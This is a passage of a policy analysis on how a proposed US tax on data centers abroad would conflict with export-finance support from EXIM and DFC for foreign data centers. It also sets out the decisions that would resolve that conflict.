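A tax on owners would not affect most of EXIM's ordinary business. The bank could help a foreign ministry buy a data center while Google paid the tax on one it owned nearby. That would be odd if the aim is to keep computing power in the US, but the two policies could legally coexist.

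If an American company owned the Salvadoran project, the conflict would be direct, because the government would be subsidizing an investment that it was also discouraging with a tax. At 2 percentage points below the market rate, the $500 million of federal loans in the example would save the owner about $27.5 million over five years. A 10 percent tax on the project's cost would take $60 million.

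Trump's reasons conflict with ExportAI more broadly than the tax does. If he is right that China will "take" data centers abroad, a center owned by a foreign government ministry is at least as exposed as one owned by Google. ExportAI is based on the opposite view, that American equipment abroad keeps Chinese suppliers out.

The administration could reconcile the two by financing smaller data centers abroad that run government services, while keeping the largest clusters, which companies use to train the most advanced models, in the US. A limit on size would be easier to enforce than a limit on use, because a large center can switch from running models to training them.

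Renting out computing power from American data centers would satisfy both policies best. The buildings and chips would stay in the US, and EXIM could insure or guarantee a foreign customer's contract. But this wouldn't suit a government that wants its records kept in its own country, and such governments are among the most likely buyers of a national data center.

### The decisions that would resolve the conflict

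A written tax proposal would answer the most questions if it specified whether owners or builders would pay, how large a data center must be to be taxed, and whether existing sites would be included. It should also specify how the tax would treat projects that already have federal loans. Exempting them would protect the agencies' borrowers, but companies might then seek federal loans they don't need, just to avoid the tax.

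The White House could act sooner by telling EXIM and DFC in writing which foreign data centers they may support. If it ruled out American-owned centers, EXIM could continue most of its export loans, while DFC would have to change its plans. If it ruled out all foreign data centers, ExportAI would lose some of its largest potential deals and be left mostly with software, security and smaller equipment sales.

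The agencies' decisions on El Salvador and Turkey would show what the policy means in practice. EXIM has to notify Congress before it gives final approval to a large loan, so its board agendas could provide an early sign. An approval would be most informative if the agency disclosed who would own the data center, because a tax on American owners would be compatible with a loan to a Salvadoran ministry but not with one to a Dell or Nvidia venture.

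Until then, foreign buyers have to plan around the uncertainty. A ministry that only wants to buy American servers has little reason to worry about the tax, but one that wants an American company to build and run its data center for ten years may reasonably ask who would pay it if it became law. The contract should specify who.
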